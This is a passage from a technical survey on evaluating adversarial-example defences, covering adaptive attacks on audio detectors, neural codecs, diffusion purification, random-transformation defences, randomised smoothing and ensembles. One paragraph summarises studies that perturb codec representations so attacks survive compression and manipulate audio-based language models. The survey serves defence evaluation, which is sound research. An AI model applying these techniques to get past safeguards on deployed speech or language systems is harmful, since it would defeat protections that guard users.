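Hussain and colleagues count a detector as broken once its AUC falls to 0.5 or below. Quantisation did worst by this measure, since the adversarial recordings nearly always gave more consistent transcripts than the harmless ones. Mel inversion and LPC broke only when the initial bound was 4,000, at mean distortions of about 2,461 and 2,167 respectively. The mel inversion figure comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 2,479. These perturbations are clearly audible, peaking at roughly 18% and 15% of the recording's peak, compared with 0.5% without a defence.

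The attack failed against LPC when it used the identity as a stand-in for the transformation. Hussain and colleagues raised the bound from 2,000 to 16,000, which made the perturbation louder than the speech, but the detector's AUC was still 1.0. The attack failed even on the untransformed recording, where the character error rate relative to the target was about 0.3, apparently because the bad gradient from the LPC term of the loss interfered with optimising the other term. An evaluator who tried only the identity would have reported a perfect detector, but the attack using a differentiable version of LPC broke it with about an eighth of the distortion.

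### Do perceptual representations resist attack?

Hussain and colleagues conclude that mel inversion and LPC are more robust because they keep only the information that matters for hearing speech. To survive mel inversion, a perturbation has to change the energy in the mel bands, and to survive LPC it has to change the filter that shapes the speech sounds. A faint perturbation that depends on precise sample values does neither. This explanation is plausible and fits the order of the results, since filtering, which changes the recording least, added almost nothing to the required distortion.

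But the attack may also have optimised poorly. With a bound of 500, the mel attack produced the target on the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, and the LPC attack 43%. Without a detector, attacks on the same recogniser produced the target every time, at a mean distortion of 81. The two terms of the loss evidently conflicted, but the attack kept their weights equal and always started from an unchanged recording. The gradient for mel inversion also had to pass through many iterations of a phase-estimation algorithm, which can make gradients unusable.

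The distortions of 2,461 and 2,167 are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a better attack could close. A fairer test would vary the weights, start from a perturbation that already fools the recogniser, and run until the loss stops improving. Hussain and colleagues also tested perturbations made for the undefended recogniser, scaled up to 8,000, and the detector's AUC was still 0.99. That attack was static, so the result doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

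*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses adversarial audio to build CAPTCHAs, repeats the original result without such a test, citing WaveGuard for the claim that an attacker needs a distortion above 2,000 to get past these two transformations.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* gives another reason for caution. Its attack alters the speech features of each recording, then turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio from such features. With WaveGuard as a preprocessing step, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate on English speech from 6.8% to 57.0%. PGD on the waveform raised it to 15.5%, and one older waveform attack raised it to 55.4%. Listeners judged 86% of the pairs of clean and adversarial recordings indistinguishable.

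This attack used only an undefended Whisper model and did not account for WaveGuard, so it was not adaptive. Its goal was to cause any transcription error, and the test measured transcript errors rather than how often WaveGuard flagged the recording. The result therefore doesn't show that the detector is broken, but it does suggest that the largest change to a single sample is a poor measure of audibility for this kind of attack. A regenerated recording can differ greatly in its samples and still sound normal, so a required distortion of 2,000 may not protect against an attacker who changes the features directly.

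### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech even further. An encoder turns the waveform into vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Each additional codebook quantises the error left by the previous ones. A decoder then rebuilds the audio. A codec with more codebooks preserves more detail, which may include more of the perturbation.

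*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests three neural audio codecs as preprocessing for Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0. It uses one static attack and two adaptive ones, all meant only to cause transcription errors. In the static test, PGD with a bound of 0.001 (on waveforms between −1 and 1) raised Whisper's word error rate to 38.5% without a codec and 10.5% with one of the three, EnCodec, using six codebooks. The first adaptive attack used the identity function as a stand-in for the codec and averaged the loss over slightly noisy copies. Even with a bound of 0.005, it raised the error rate only to 7.1%, compared with 5.3% for clean speech without a codec.

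An adaptive attack with five times the distortion did less damage than one that ignored the defence, and its loss barely improved during optimisation, which suggests that its gradients were poor. Using the identity to approximate the gradient worked much better against MP3, where the same attack raised Whisper's error rate to 59%.

Prescott and colleagues' second adaptive attack replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average. For a vector $r$ and entries $e_j$,

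$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(-\|r-e_m\|^2/\tau)}, \qquad \tilde Q(r) = \sum_j w_j\, e_j.$$

Suppose the codebook has only the entries 0 and 1, and $r = 0.3$. The real quantiser outputs 0, and its slope is zero. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the average is 0.40 and its slope is 0.48. At 0.1, the average is 0.02, much closer to the real output, and the slope is still 0.35. At 0.01, the slope is practically zero again. Prescott and colleagues lower the temperature from about 1 to 0.1 during the attack. They use the soft version in both the forward and backward passes, and the final test uses the real codec.

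This attack caused considerably more errors than the identity, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. An intermediate number had seemed safest in the static test, but that advantage largely disappeared under this attack. The attack used the same temperature schedule for every codec, so tuning the schedule for each one could cause even more errors.

Results for language models that accept audio follow the same pattern. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec stopped almost all of its attacks, which were optimised without the codec, and warns that an adaptive attacker might get past it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) accounts for compression by perturbing a codec's internal representation instead of the waveform. The codec discards many changes to the waveform but largely preserves its own representation,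 so the perturbation survives compression. This resembles the change of variables that Athalye and colleagues proposed in 2018. The attacker searches among recordings that the transformation will leave mostly intact, and so doesn't need an accurate gradient for the compression step.

### Diffusion purification

The reported accuracy of image defences that use diffusion models fell over several rounds of evaluation as the gradients improved. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, an influential defence from 2022, adds enough random noise to the incoming image to mask a small perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

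Every denoising step is differentiable, but ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of each one. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that backpropagating through just five steps of a 2-gigabyte model can take up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Many evaluators therefore used the identity as a stand-in for the whole purifier. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. This method needs little memory and gives an exact gradient in theory, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

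In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This made ordinary backpropagation feasible, and they still tested the final image against the real defence. Where memory allowed, they differentiated the defence itself. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

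| Defence | BPDA | Direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (no diffusion model) | 47.2% | 0% |

The adjoint method, the more careful gradient used by DiffPure's designers, left the defence with 74.4% accuracy, only slightly closer to the final figure than BPDA's result. On SODEF, another defence without a diffusion model, the adjoint gradient left 57.8% accuracy and the exact gradient 49.3%. The classifier had 53.7% with no defence, so SODEF had made it less robust. The choice of optimiser mattered too. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein proposed as a standard test, left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, well above the 46.8% left by PGD with averaging over the purifier's randomness.

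Lee and Kim's surrogate is still an approximation, so an exact gradient might have lowered the figures further. Gradient checkpointing, as described in Du, Hill and Cai's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), computes exact gradients using less memory but more time. During the forward pass, the attack saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. It then works backwards through the steps, reloading each saved image, recomputing that step, and multiplying the incoming gradient by the step's derivative. The graphics card holds the full computation for only one step at a time, and the result is the exact gradient for that draw of noise.

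Evaluations of DiffPure with checkpointing or similar methods have given fairly consistent results. *DiffAttack* (2023), which recomputes the purification in segments and adds a loss on the intermediate images, reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 46.9%. *ADBM* (2024) used exact gradients with many random samples and reported 45.8% accuracy, compared with 71.3% in the original evaluation and 51.1% in a repetition of Lee and Kim's method. Du and colleagues measured 45.7% with one purification per image and 42.8% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications.

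The differences between the lowest figures are small, given that these studies used different classifiers and that Lee and Kim and *ADBM* used only 512 test images, for which sampling error alone is about two percentage points. Attacks with exact gradients mostly confirmed the surrogate's result that the original evaluation had overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 25 points. *DiffAttack* notes that leading defences without diffusion models reached about 65% in the same setting, so the correction moved DiffPure from above them to well below them. DiffPure still gives some protection, since comparable attacks reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to about 0%.

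The surrogate doesn't always come so close. On a version of the purifier that uses discrete denoising steps, Du and colleagues measured 40.2% accuracy with their exact attack, while *DiffAttack* had reported 54.7%. Against purification with an energy-based model, which improves the image by repeated noisy gradient steps, they reduced accuracy to 7.8%. They also found that some published attacks looked too strong. An image may be counted as broken as soon as one random purification fails, even if purification usually works on it. When they retested *DiffAttack*'s images with new noise, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.5% instead of the published 46.9%.

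In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) offer an explanation for the strength of exact gradients. They claim to prove that an attack using these gradients targets the diffusion model itself and steers its output, whereas the defence was built on the assumption that the model would bring any image back towards natural ones. An attack that uses an identity stand-in can't do this deliberately, because the stand-in contains no information about how the purifier responds to a change in its input.

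Exact gradients remain slow to compute, particularly when the attacker needs them for many random purifications of the same image. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) saves time by computing a quick gradient at each purified image, combining these gradients, and passing the result back through one real purification. In tests on DiffPure at a bound of 4/255, average accuracy was 76.3% under BPDA, 69.8% under PGD with real gradients, and 66.6% under DiffHammer. DiffHammer also chooses which purifications to attack, so its gradients alone don't explain the drop from 69.8% to 66.6%. At this smaller bound, the gap between BPDA's identity approximation and the real gradient was also much narrower than in Lee and Kim's tests.

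Evaluators still disagree about whether exact gradients are practical to compute. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) criticises earlier approximations and uses checkpointing throughout. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes exact gradients as hard to compute efficiently and presents the surrogate process as the alternative.

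An attack may appear to use exact gradients without doing so. Some purifiers run their own gradient descent on the image, with an update such as $u_{k+1} = u_k - \eta \nabla E(u_k)$, where $E$ is an energy function. The derivative of one such step is $I - \eta \nabla^2 E(u_k)$, which involves second derivatives. *TARO* (2026) points out that standard software discards the information needed to compute them unless the evaluator asks to keep it. The attack then runs without an error but treats $\nabla E$ as a constant.

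The derivative of each step becomes the identity, so the supposed white-box attack becomes BPDA with the identity as its stand-in. If $\eta \nabla^2 E$ is 0.5 in some direction, the true derivative over ten steps is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, while the faulty calculation gives 1. The attack then greatly overestimates how much of a change in that direction will survive purification, and wastes distortion on it. An evaluator can catch this error by changing the input slightly while holding the random noise fixed, then comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts.

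## Optimising one perturbation over many configurations

When a defence chooses its transformation at random, even an exact gradient is only right for one choice. The next run draws another crop, mask or noise pattern, and a perturbation that has just worked may fail. A detector with several possible settings poses the same problem without any randomness. In both cases, the attacker needs one perturbation that works across configurations. The usual approach is to minimise a joint objective, which for $n$ configurations with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ is

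$$J(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(x+\delta).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of $J$ is the average of the $n$ separate gradients. If the defence draws its configuration $r$ from a distribution, the average becomes an expectation and the same rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell_r(x+\delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_\delta\, \ell_r(x+\delta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\delta\, \ell_{r_i}(x+\delta).$$

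EOT uses this estimate at every attack step. The attacker draws $n$ configurations, runs the defence once with each, backpropagates each loss to the same input, averages the gradients and takes one step. In the threat model that Athalye and colleagues use for EOT, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draw that the defence will make at test time.

The rule assumes that the distribution doesn't depend on the input and that the losses are reasonably smooth. Rounding breaks the second assumption. If a defence adds uniform noise to a pixel and then rounds it, the average output can rise steadily with the input, but the gradient of each draw is zero, so the average gradient is zero too. Here EOT needs to use BPDA in every draw.

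### Mean, weighted sum and worst case

A perturbation can have a low average or summed loss even when one configuration still rejects the input. Suppose a negative loss means success, and the attacker has found two perturbations against a detector with two settings.

| Perturbation | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Mean | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 1 |
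| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A has a much better mean than B, even though setting 2 rejects A and both settings accept B. A weighted sum ranks B first only if the weight on setting 2 exceeds about 0.79, and the attacker would have to know in advance which setting needs the extra weight. The worst case, $\max_i \ell_i$, ranks B first without any tuning and is negative exactly when every setting accepts the input.

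The worst case is harder to optimise, because its gradient comes from a single configuration at a time. If two configurations conflict, the search can swing between them and undo its own progress. A smooth version helps:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta \ell_i}.$$

Its gradient is a weighted average of the configurations' gradients, with configuration $i$ weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta \ell_i}$. With $\beta = 1$, nearly all of the weight for perturbation A falls on setting 2. Clipping each loss at zero before summing has a similar effect.

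The right objective depends on how the defence uses its configurations. If every configuration must accept the input, the attacker should minimise the worst-case loss. If the defence draws one configuration per input, the attacker should aim to succeed on as many draws as possible, and requiring success on all of them may add unnecessary distortion. One very hard configuration in a hundred would dominate a worst-case loss, though ignoring it would lower the success rate by only one percentage point.

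### A fixed grid or fresh draws

The attacker also has to choose which configurations to include. A fixed grid, such as the three prefix lengths in the attack on the temporal dependency detector, makes the loss deterministic, so its values are mostly comparable from step to step and the attacker can tell when every condition holds. However, the perturbation may fit the grid and fail between its points. Drawing new configurations at random at each step covers the whole distribution over time but makes the loss noisy, so a low value may reflect an easy draw rather than a better perturbation. A grid suits a defence with one or two numerical settings, but a defence that masks thousands of pixels at random has far too many configurations for a grid to cover.

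Either way, the perturbation needs to be tested on configurations that were not used to optimise it. Like a model's accuracy on its training data, success on the configurations used in the optimisation can overstate performance on new ones.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats EOT itself as a transfer attack, because EOT optimises against an average over the purifier's randomness and is then tested on a single draw. The paper found that attack gradients under two different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.08. The EOT gradient and the gradient under one fixed seed had a correlation of 0.17, which the paper takes as a sign that EOT does not approximate the true gradient faithfully.

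The figures support the milder conclusion that an attacker who can't predict the draw has much less useful information than one who can. EOT may still estimate the average gradient well, despite the low correlation with one draw. If single-draw gradients have equal length and correlate at $\rho$ with one another, their exact average correlates with any one of them at $\sqrt{\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.08$ that is about 0.28, even with unlimited draws, and an average of about six draws would give the observed 0.17.

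### Gradient noise and what it costs

If the gradient from a single draw has variance $\sigma^2$, the average gradient over $n$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the defence.

An L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 over the defence's randomness, with a standard deviation of 1 between draws. If the errors are roughly normal, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, while averaging 10 draws gives it 62% of the time, 40 draws 74% and 400 draws 98%. A 200-step attack with 40 draws per step needs 8,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 200 for plain PGD.

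An attack can recover from a wrong sign at one step, because later steps use new draws and the errors partly cancel. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) cites a bound for smooth convex problems in which the error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $n$ draws per step replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the noise term depends on the total number of draws, $nT$. By this bound, an attacker can compensate for few draws per step by taking many small steps. Attacks on neural networks aren't convex problems, so the bound is only a guide.

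Repeating the whole attack is a poor substitute for either. If each run follows a bad gradient, more runs give more bad perturbations.

### Averaging gradients, not finished perturbations

Mixup inference shows how much it matters where the attacker averages. The defence blends the input with other images, $\tilde{x}_k = 0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k$, and averages the logits over the blends. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version that uses 15 randomly chosen images whose predicted labels differ from the input's. Blending shrinks a perturbation to 60% of its size, and the defence's designers expected the large shift towards another image to disrupt what remained of it.

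The designers tested the defence on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, using a base model that had already undergone a form of adversarial training. They reported 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% under their adaptive attack. The undefended base model had 42.5%. An appendix described an adaptive attack that averaged the gradient over blends, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the code instead ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. Those perturbations can cancel out. If one run raises a pixel by 8/255 and another lowers it by 8/255, the average leaves it unchanged, though either run alone might have succeeded.

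Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack. At each of 50 PGD steps, they drew 15 new images, averaged the logits as the defence does, and computed one gradient through all the blends. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, within 1.4 points of the base model without the defence. They needed no extra averaging because the defence's 15 blends already stabilised the gradient. They suggest that more steps or repetitions could lower accuracy further.

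ME-Net classifies only one random reconstruction of the image, so the attacker has to do all the averaging over reconstructions. Its original evaluation used BPDA with several random restarts, but only one random mask at each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack with 200 steps and then averaged the gradient over 40 masks per step.

| CIFAR-10 model, bound 8/255 | BPDA, one mask per step | BPDA, 40 masks per step |
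|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The same classifier architecture keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it weaker. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used to generate the training examples applied BPDA without averaging, and so rarely found the worst cases.

They also investigated why the standard model kept 15% accuracy. BPDA relies on the preprocessing being close to the identity, but the reconstruction restored so few of the missing pixels that its output was almost the same as the masked image. Carrying the gradient through the mask and approximating only the reconstruction worked slightly worse, although it should have worked better. They then attacked the classifier without any preprocessing and could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked images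 had apparently made the network itself somewhat robust, which explains most of the remaining accuracy and suggests that a better attack on the full defence would gain little.

### Reading convergence

An evaluator can check whether an attack uses enough draws by doubling the number until the result stops changing. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) provides the data for this check on the defence it proposes. DRIFT passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, before an ordinary classifier. Training pushes the filters' gradients apart so that a perturbation made for one filter transfers poorly to the others. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, under PGD with different numbers of EOT draws per step.

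| Bound | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At 1/255, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 lowers the defence's accuracy by about one point, so the attack is close to the limit of what more draws can achieve. At 8/255 the same doubling lowers accuracy by 6.34 points, and nothing in the row suggests that 20 draws are enough. Each measured accuracy is an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack, and the bound is still falling at 20 draws.

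Guesmi and Shafique use five draws in their main comparison with other defences. They report 56.74% accuracy for this model at 4/255 under EOT and 64.17% when the attack also uses BPDA, and they highlight the higher number. The filters are differentiable, so replacing them with the identity in BPDA discards a usable gradient and weakens the attack. In their appendix, they report 38.57% accuracy with 20 draws and the real gradient.

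Sampling may be unnecessary here. If the choice among four filters is the only randomness, the attacker can run all four at each step and get the exact average with less computation than five random draws, which miss at least one filter 77% of the time.

The theory behind DRIFT also does not rule out a joint attack, because its theorem limits only how well a perturbation made on a single filter transfers to the rest. If the four gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, their average has a cosine of one half with each, so a small step along it improves the attack on every filter at once. Divergent gradients slow the attacker down, but only gradients that point against each other can prevent a joint step from improving the attack on every filter.

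### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a 2019 defence by Raff and colleagues, has far more configurations than DRIFT. It picks several image transformations, such as blurs, noise, colour shifts and crops, and applies them in random order with random strengths. There are 30,240 ways to choose and order 5 of 10 groups of transformations, before counting the random strengths. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), BaRT was a response to EOT.

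Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, because its code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a bound of 16/255. All the attacks used EOT and 40 steps, and differed only in how they obtained the gradient of each transformation. Approximating the transformations with trained networks, as the original evaluation did, reduced accuracy from 88% to 52%. Treating each transformation as the identity when computing gradients reduced it to 36%. Using exact gradients where they existed and trained networks for the rest reduced it to 25%. The attack using only trained networks was weaker partly because each network's output pixels depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels further. Averaging doesn't correct this error because it reduces only noise, not bias.

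They then built a stronger version of the defence using only differentiable transformations and tuned it automatically. Standard EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette only from 89% to 71%, which could have been mistaken for real robustness. Their own attack reduced it to 6%.

The first improvement was to the loss. Standard EOT averages the cross-entropy of each draw, whereas this defence averages class probabilities over its draws, and the two can give very different results. If the true class has a probability of 0.999 on one draw and 0.01 on another, the mean cross-entropy is 2.3, the same as for a single image whose true class has a probability of 0.10. But the averaged probability is 0.5045, so with two classes the defence still returns the right label. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the logits and applied the margin loss to the result. Of the losses they compared, this one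 gave gradients with the least variance, and standard EOT gave gradients with the most.

The attack also halved the gradient flowing through the network's main layers, so that its shortcut connections counted for more, and used an optimiser that combines several momentum terms. Momentum carries over information from earlier draws, which acts as additional averaging. Accuracy fell to 23% with the new optimiser and the old loss, and to 51% with the new loss and gradient scaling but no momentum. Only the full combination brought it down to 6%, and accuracy took more than a thousand steps to level off.

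On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 34% accuracy under standard EOT and 30% under the new attack. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) cites a similar figure, 29% under a tailored attack, as a reason to count BaRT among the few defences that have lasted. BaRT seems to retain some robustness on CIFAR-10, but less than ordinary adversarial training, for which Sitawarin and colleagues measured 45% in the same comparison, at about the same accuracy on clean images.

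### When averaging makes no difference

Some random defences have little effect on the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than plain PGD against its defence, and that accuracy stayed stable under attacks with 1,000 steps or 10 restarts. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 draws per step after a pilot test showed no significant gain from more. These numbers don't carry over to other defences, as DRIFT's losses between 10 and 20 draws show.

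When EOT doesn't improve an attack, the gradient may already be steady with one draw, or it may be wrong in a way that averaging cannot fix. An evaluator can tell which by computing two averages from separate sets of draws. If the averages disagree, the attack needs more draws. If they agree, the evaluator should take a small step along the shared direction and measure the real defence's average loss on fresh draws. If that loss doesn't improve, the gradient calculation is wrong.

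### What counts as success

Against a random defence, a given adversarial input succeeds with some probability $p$ per draw. Whether $p$ is high enough depends on whether the attacker needs to succeed on just one of several draws or on all of them. With $p = 0.3$, an attacker who may submit the input five times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$. With $p = 0.9$, an attacker who must pass five independent checks succeeds with probability only $0.9^5 = 0.59$.

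An evaluator should estimate $p$ for each input, because an average over images is not enough for this calculation. An average of 0.5 could mean that every adversarial input works half the time, in which case five attempts succeed 97% of the time. It could also mean that half the inputs always work and the other half never do, in which case five attempts with any one input are no better than one.

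Sitawarin and colleagues generated each adversarial image once, tested it with ten random seeds and reported the average accuracy. Ten draws are adequate for an average over many images but estimate $p$ only roughly for a single image. An image that succeeds in all ten draws could still have a true success rate of about 75%. The estimate is even less reliable when the attacker picks a candidate because it did well in those same draws. Out of 100 candidates that each work half the time, about three will pass five tests in a row by luck, so the final estimate needs new draws after the candidate is chosen.

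Standard attack software can overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence. AutoAttack usually stops working on an image at the first misclassification, which is sensible for a deterministic model. Against the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues, this meant stopping after a single random draw caused an error, and accuracy on fresh draws was still 85%. Counting every image misclassified at least once during the attack as an error lowered accuracy to 77%, still far above the 6% that a suitable attack reached.

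Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue that evaluators should judge the expected classifier, $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(T(x))]$, where $T$ is the random transformation. $F$ is deterministic, so whether an image fools it doesn't vary between runs. When they tested their own purification defence, they found that the labels of some images changed from run to run if they averaged over about 10 draws, but were consistently correct if they averaged over about 150. They therefore require about 150 draws before they declare an attack successful.

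This rule prevents chance errors from being counted as adversarial examples, and it is fair if the deployed system averages that many draws. If the system uses only one draw, or ten, to save time, its chance errors are real errors that an attacker can exploit. The evaluation should use the same number of draws as the deployed defence and compare the result with the error rate on unmodified images.

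### Secret and very numerous configurations

The noise in an attacker's gradient estimate depends on how much the gradients differ across configurations, not on how many configurations exist. It is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradients and $n$ is the number of configurations sampled. The total number doesn't appear in the formula, just as an opinion pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. Two settings with opposite gradients can therefore give the attacker far more trouble than a million nearly identical crops, which give almost none. Designers often overlook this when they argue that an attacker cannot prepare for a random choice among an enormous number of configurations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes this argument about BaRT.

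In *The art of defense*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2021) protect classifiers of 3D point clouds, which are unordered sets of points in space, by shuffling the points before classification. A cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024! possible orders, and they argue that the usual 10 to 30 draws cannot recover the true gradient. In one of their tests, shuffling cut an attack's success rate from 98.87% to 0.45%, and adding EOT to an iterative attack made the attack weaker.

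These classifiers ignore the order of the points, so shuffling doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, but it also can't protect against an adversarial cloud. If $f(Px') = f(x')$ for every reordering $P$, an attacker can attack the classifier without shuffling and submit the result. The defended classifier then makes the same mistake in every order, apart from any small effect that order has on a particular network.

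Their formula, which takes the gradient with respect to the shuffled points, suggests why the attacks failed. Unless the attack puts the gradient's entries back in their original order, it moves each point according to some other point's gradient. Suppose that, along one axis, the gradient is 5 for the first of two points and −3 for the second. After a swap, the attack uses −3 for the first and 5 for the second, and moves both the wrong way. Averaging over both orders gives 1 for each point, so EOT would shift the whole object along that axis without changing its shape. This would explain why EOT did worse than the plain attack. Restoring the order makes the gradient identical for every shuffle, so one draw is enough.

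Secrecy also has a measurable but limited effect in other settings. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) combines a random, differentiable transformation with a non-differentiable one. The paper tests an attacker who applies EOT to the random part alone, then tries the results on the whole defence until one works. This attack succeeded 70% of the time. The paper calls it impractical because it relies on trial and error for the non-differentiable part, but the attacker can run those trials offline on a copy of the defence.

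Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied networks that label every pixel of an image. Rescaling and other transformations made these networks markedly more robust when the attacker did not account for them, but the gain was marginal when the attacker did. Perturbations made on networks that process an image at several scales also transferred better to other models. This fits the general pattern that optimising a perturbation over varied configurations makes it work better on configurations the attacker has not seen.

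A defence that draws a new configuration for every submission gives the attacker a new chance each time they resubmit a failed input. Using the same secret configuration every time prevents this, because a given input always gets the same result. But the attacker can still submit different inputs until one succeeds, and that input will then work every time.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a case where averaging over random draws yields a proof. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that class wins with probability $p > 1/2$. Moving the input by an L2 distance $r$ shifts the centre of the noise by $r$, and the two noise distributions overlap so much that $p$ can fall only so far. The worst possible base classifier is one whose decision boundary is a flat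 plane perpendicular to the shift, and even for that one the probability stays at or above

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This exceeds one half whenever $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no perturbation below that radius can change the answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. The argument never mentions how the attacker searches or whether the base network has useful gradients, and it assumes that the attacker knows the noise distribution.

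There is no such argument for BaRT and ME-Net, because nothing bounds how much their output distributions can change when the input changes slightly. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar distinction, concluding that randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is included in a principled way.

The proof guarantees only that the label stays the same within the radius, not that the label is correct. This form of it covers L2 perturbations, and a small L-infinity bound can allow a large L2 distance. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. For comparison, Guesmi and Shafique list certified accuracies on ImageNet for a smoothed ResNet-50 of 56% at a radius of 0.5, 28% at 2 and 20% at 3.

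A real system must also estimate $p$ from a finite sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100 noisy copies all agree, $p$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, so the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ cannot exceed 0.75, however robust the model is. If 1,000 copies all agree, the limit rises to 1.23. More noise enlarges the radius for a given $p$ but makes the images harder to classify.

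Guesmi and Shafique compare these certified figures with DRIFT's accuracy under attack, which is 65% at a radius of 0.5 and 27% at a radius of 3, and describe DRIFT as ahead by up to 19.5 points. They also warn that the two kinds of number carry different guarantees, which undercuts the ranking. A certificate gives a lower limit on accuracy that no future attack can break, apart from a small chance of sampling error, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper limit that a later attack may reduce. DRIFT's own accuracy fell when the attack used 20 draws per step instead of five.

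## Attacking ensembles of models and detectors

Designers of ensemble defences expect a perturbation to exploit errors peculiar to one model or detector, so a single perturbation should usually fail to fool many different models. The attacker again has to satisfy many configurations at once, but an ensemble uses all of them on every input, so there is no random draw to average over.

An ensemble resists attack only if no perturbation within the distortion bound fools enough of its members at once. Low, independent error rates do not guarantee this. If each of three models misclassifies 10% of the perturbed versions of an image, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of them. But that is still a vast number of perturbations, and the attacker can choose any of them.

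How much distortion an ensemble adds depends on how closely its members' gradients align. As a simplified case, treat each model as linear near the input, with a gradient $w_i$ of length 1, and let the attack on model $i$ succeed once $w_i \cdot \delta \ge 1$. Fooling one model then takes a perturbation of length 1. If every pair of gradients has the same inner product $\rho$, the shortest perturbation that fools all $n$ models points along the sum of the gradients and has length

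$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

| Inner product $\rho$ | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.29 | 3.03 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 10 |

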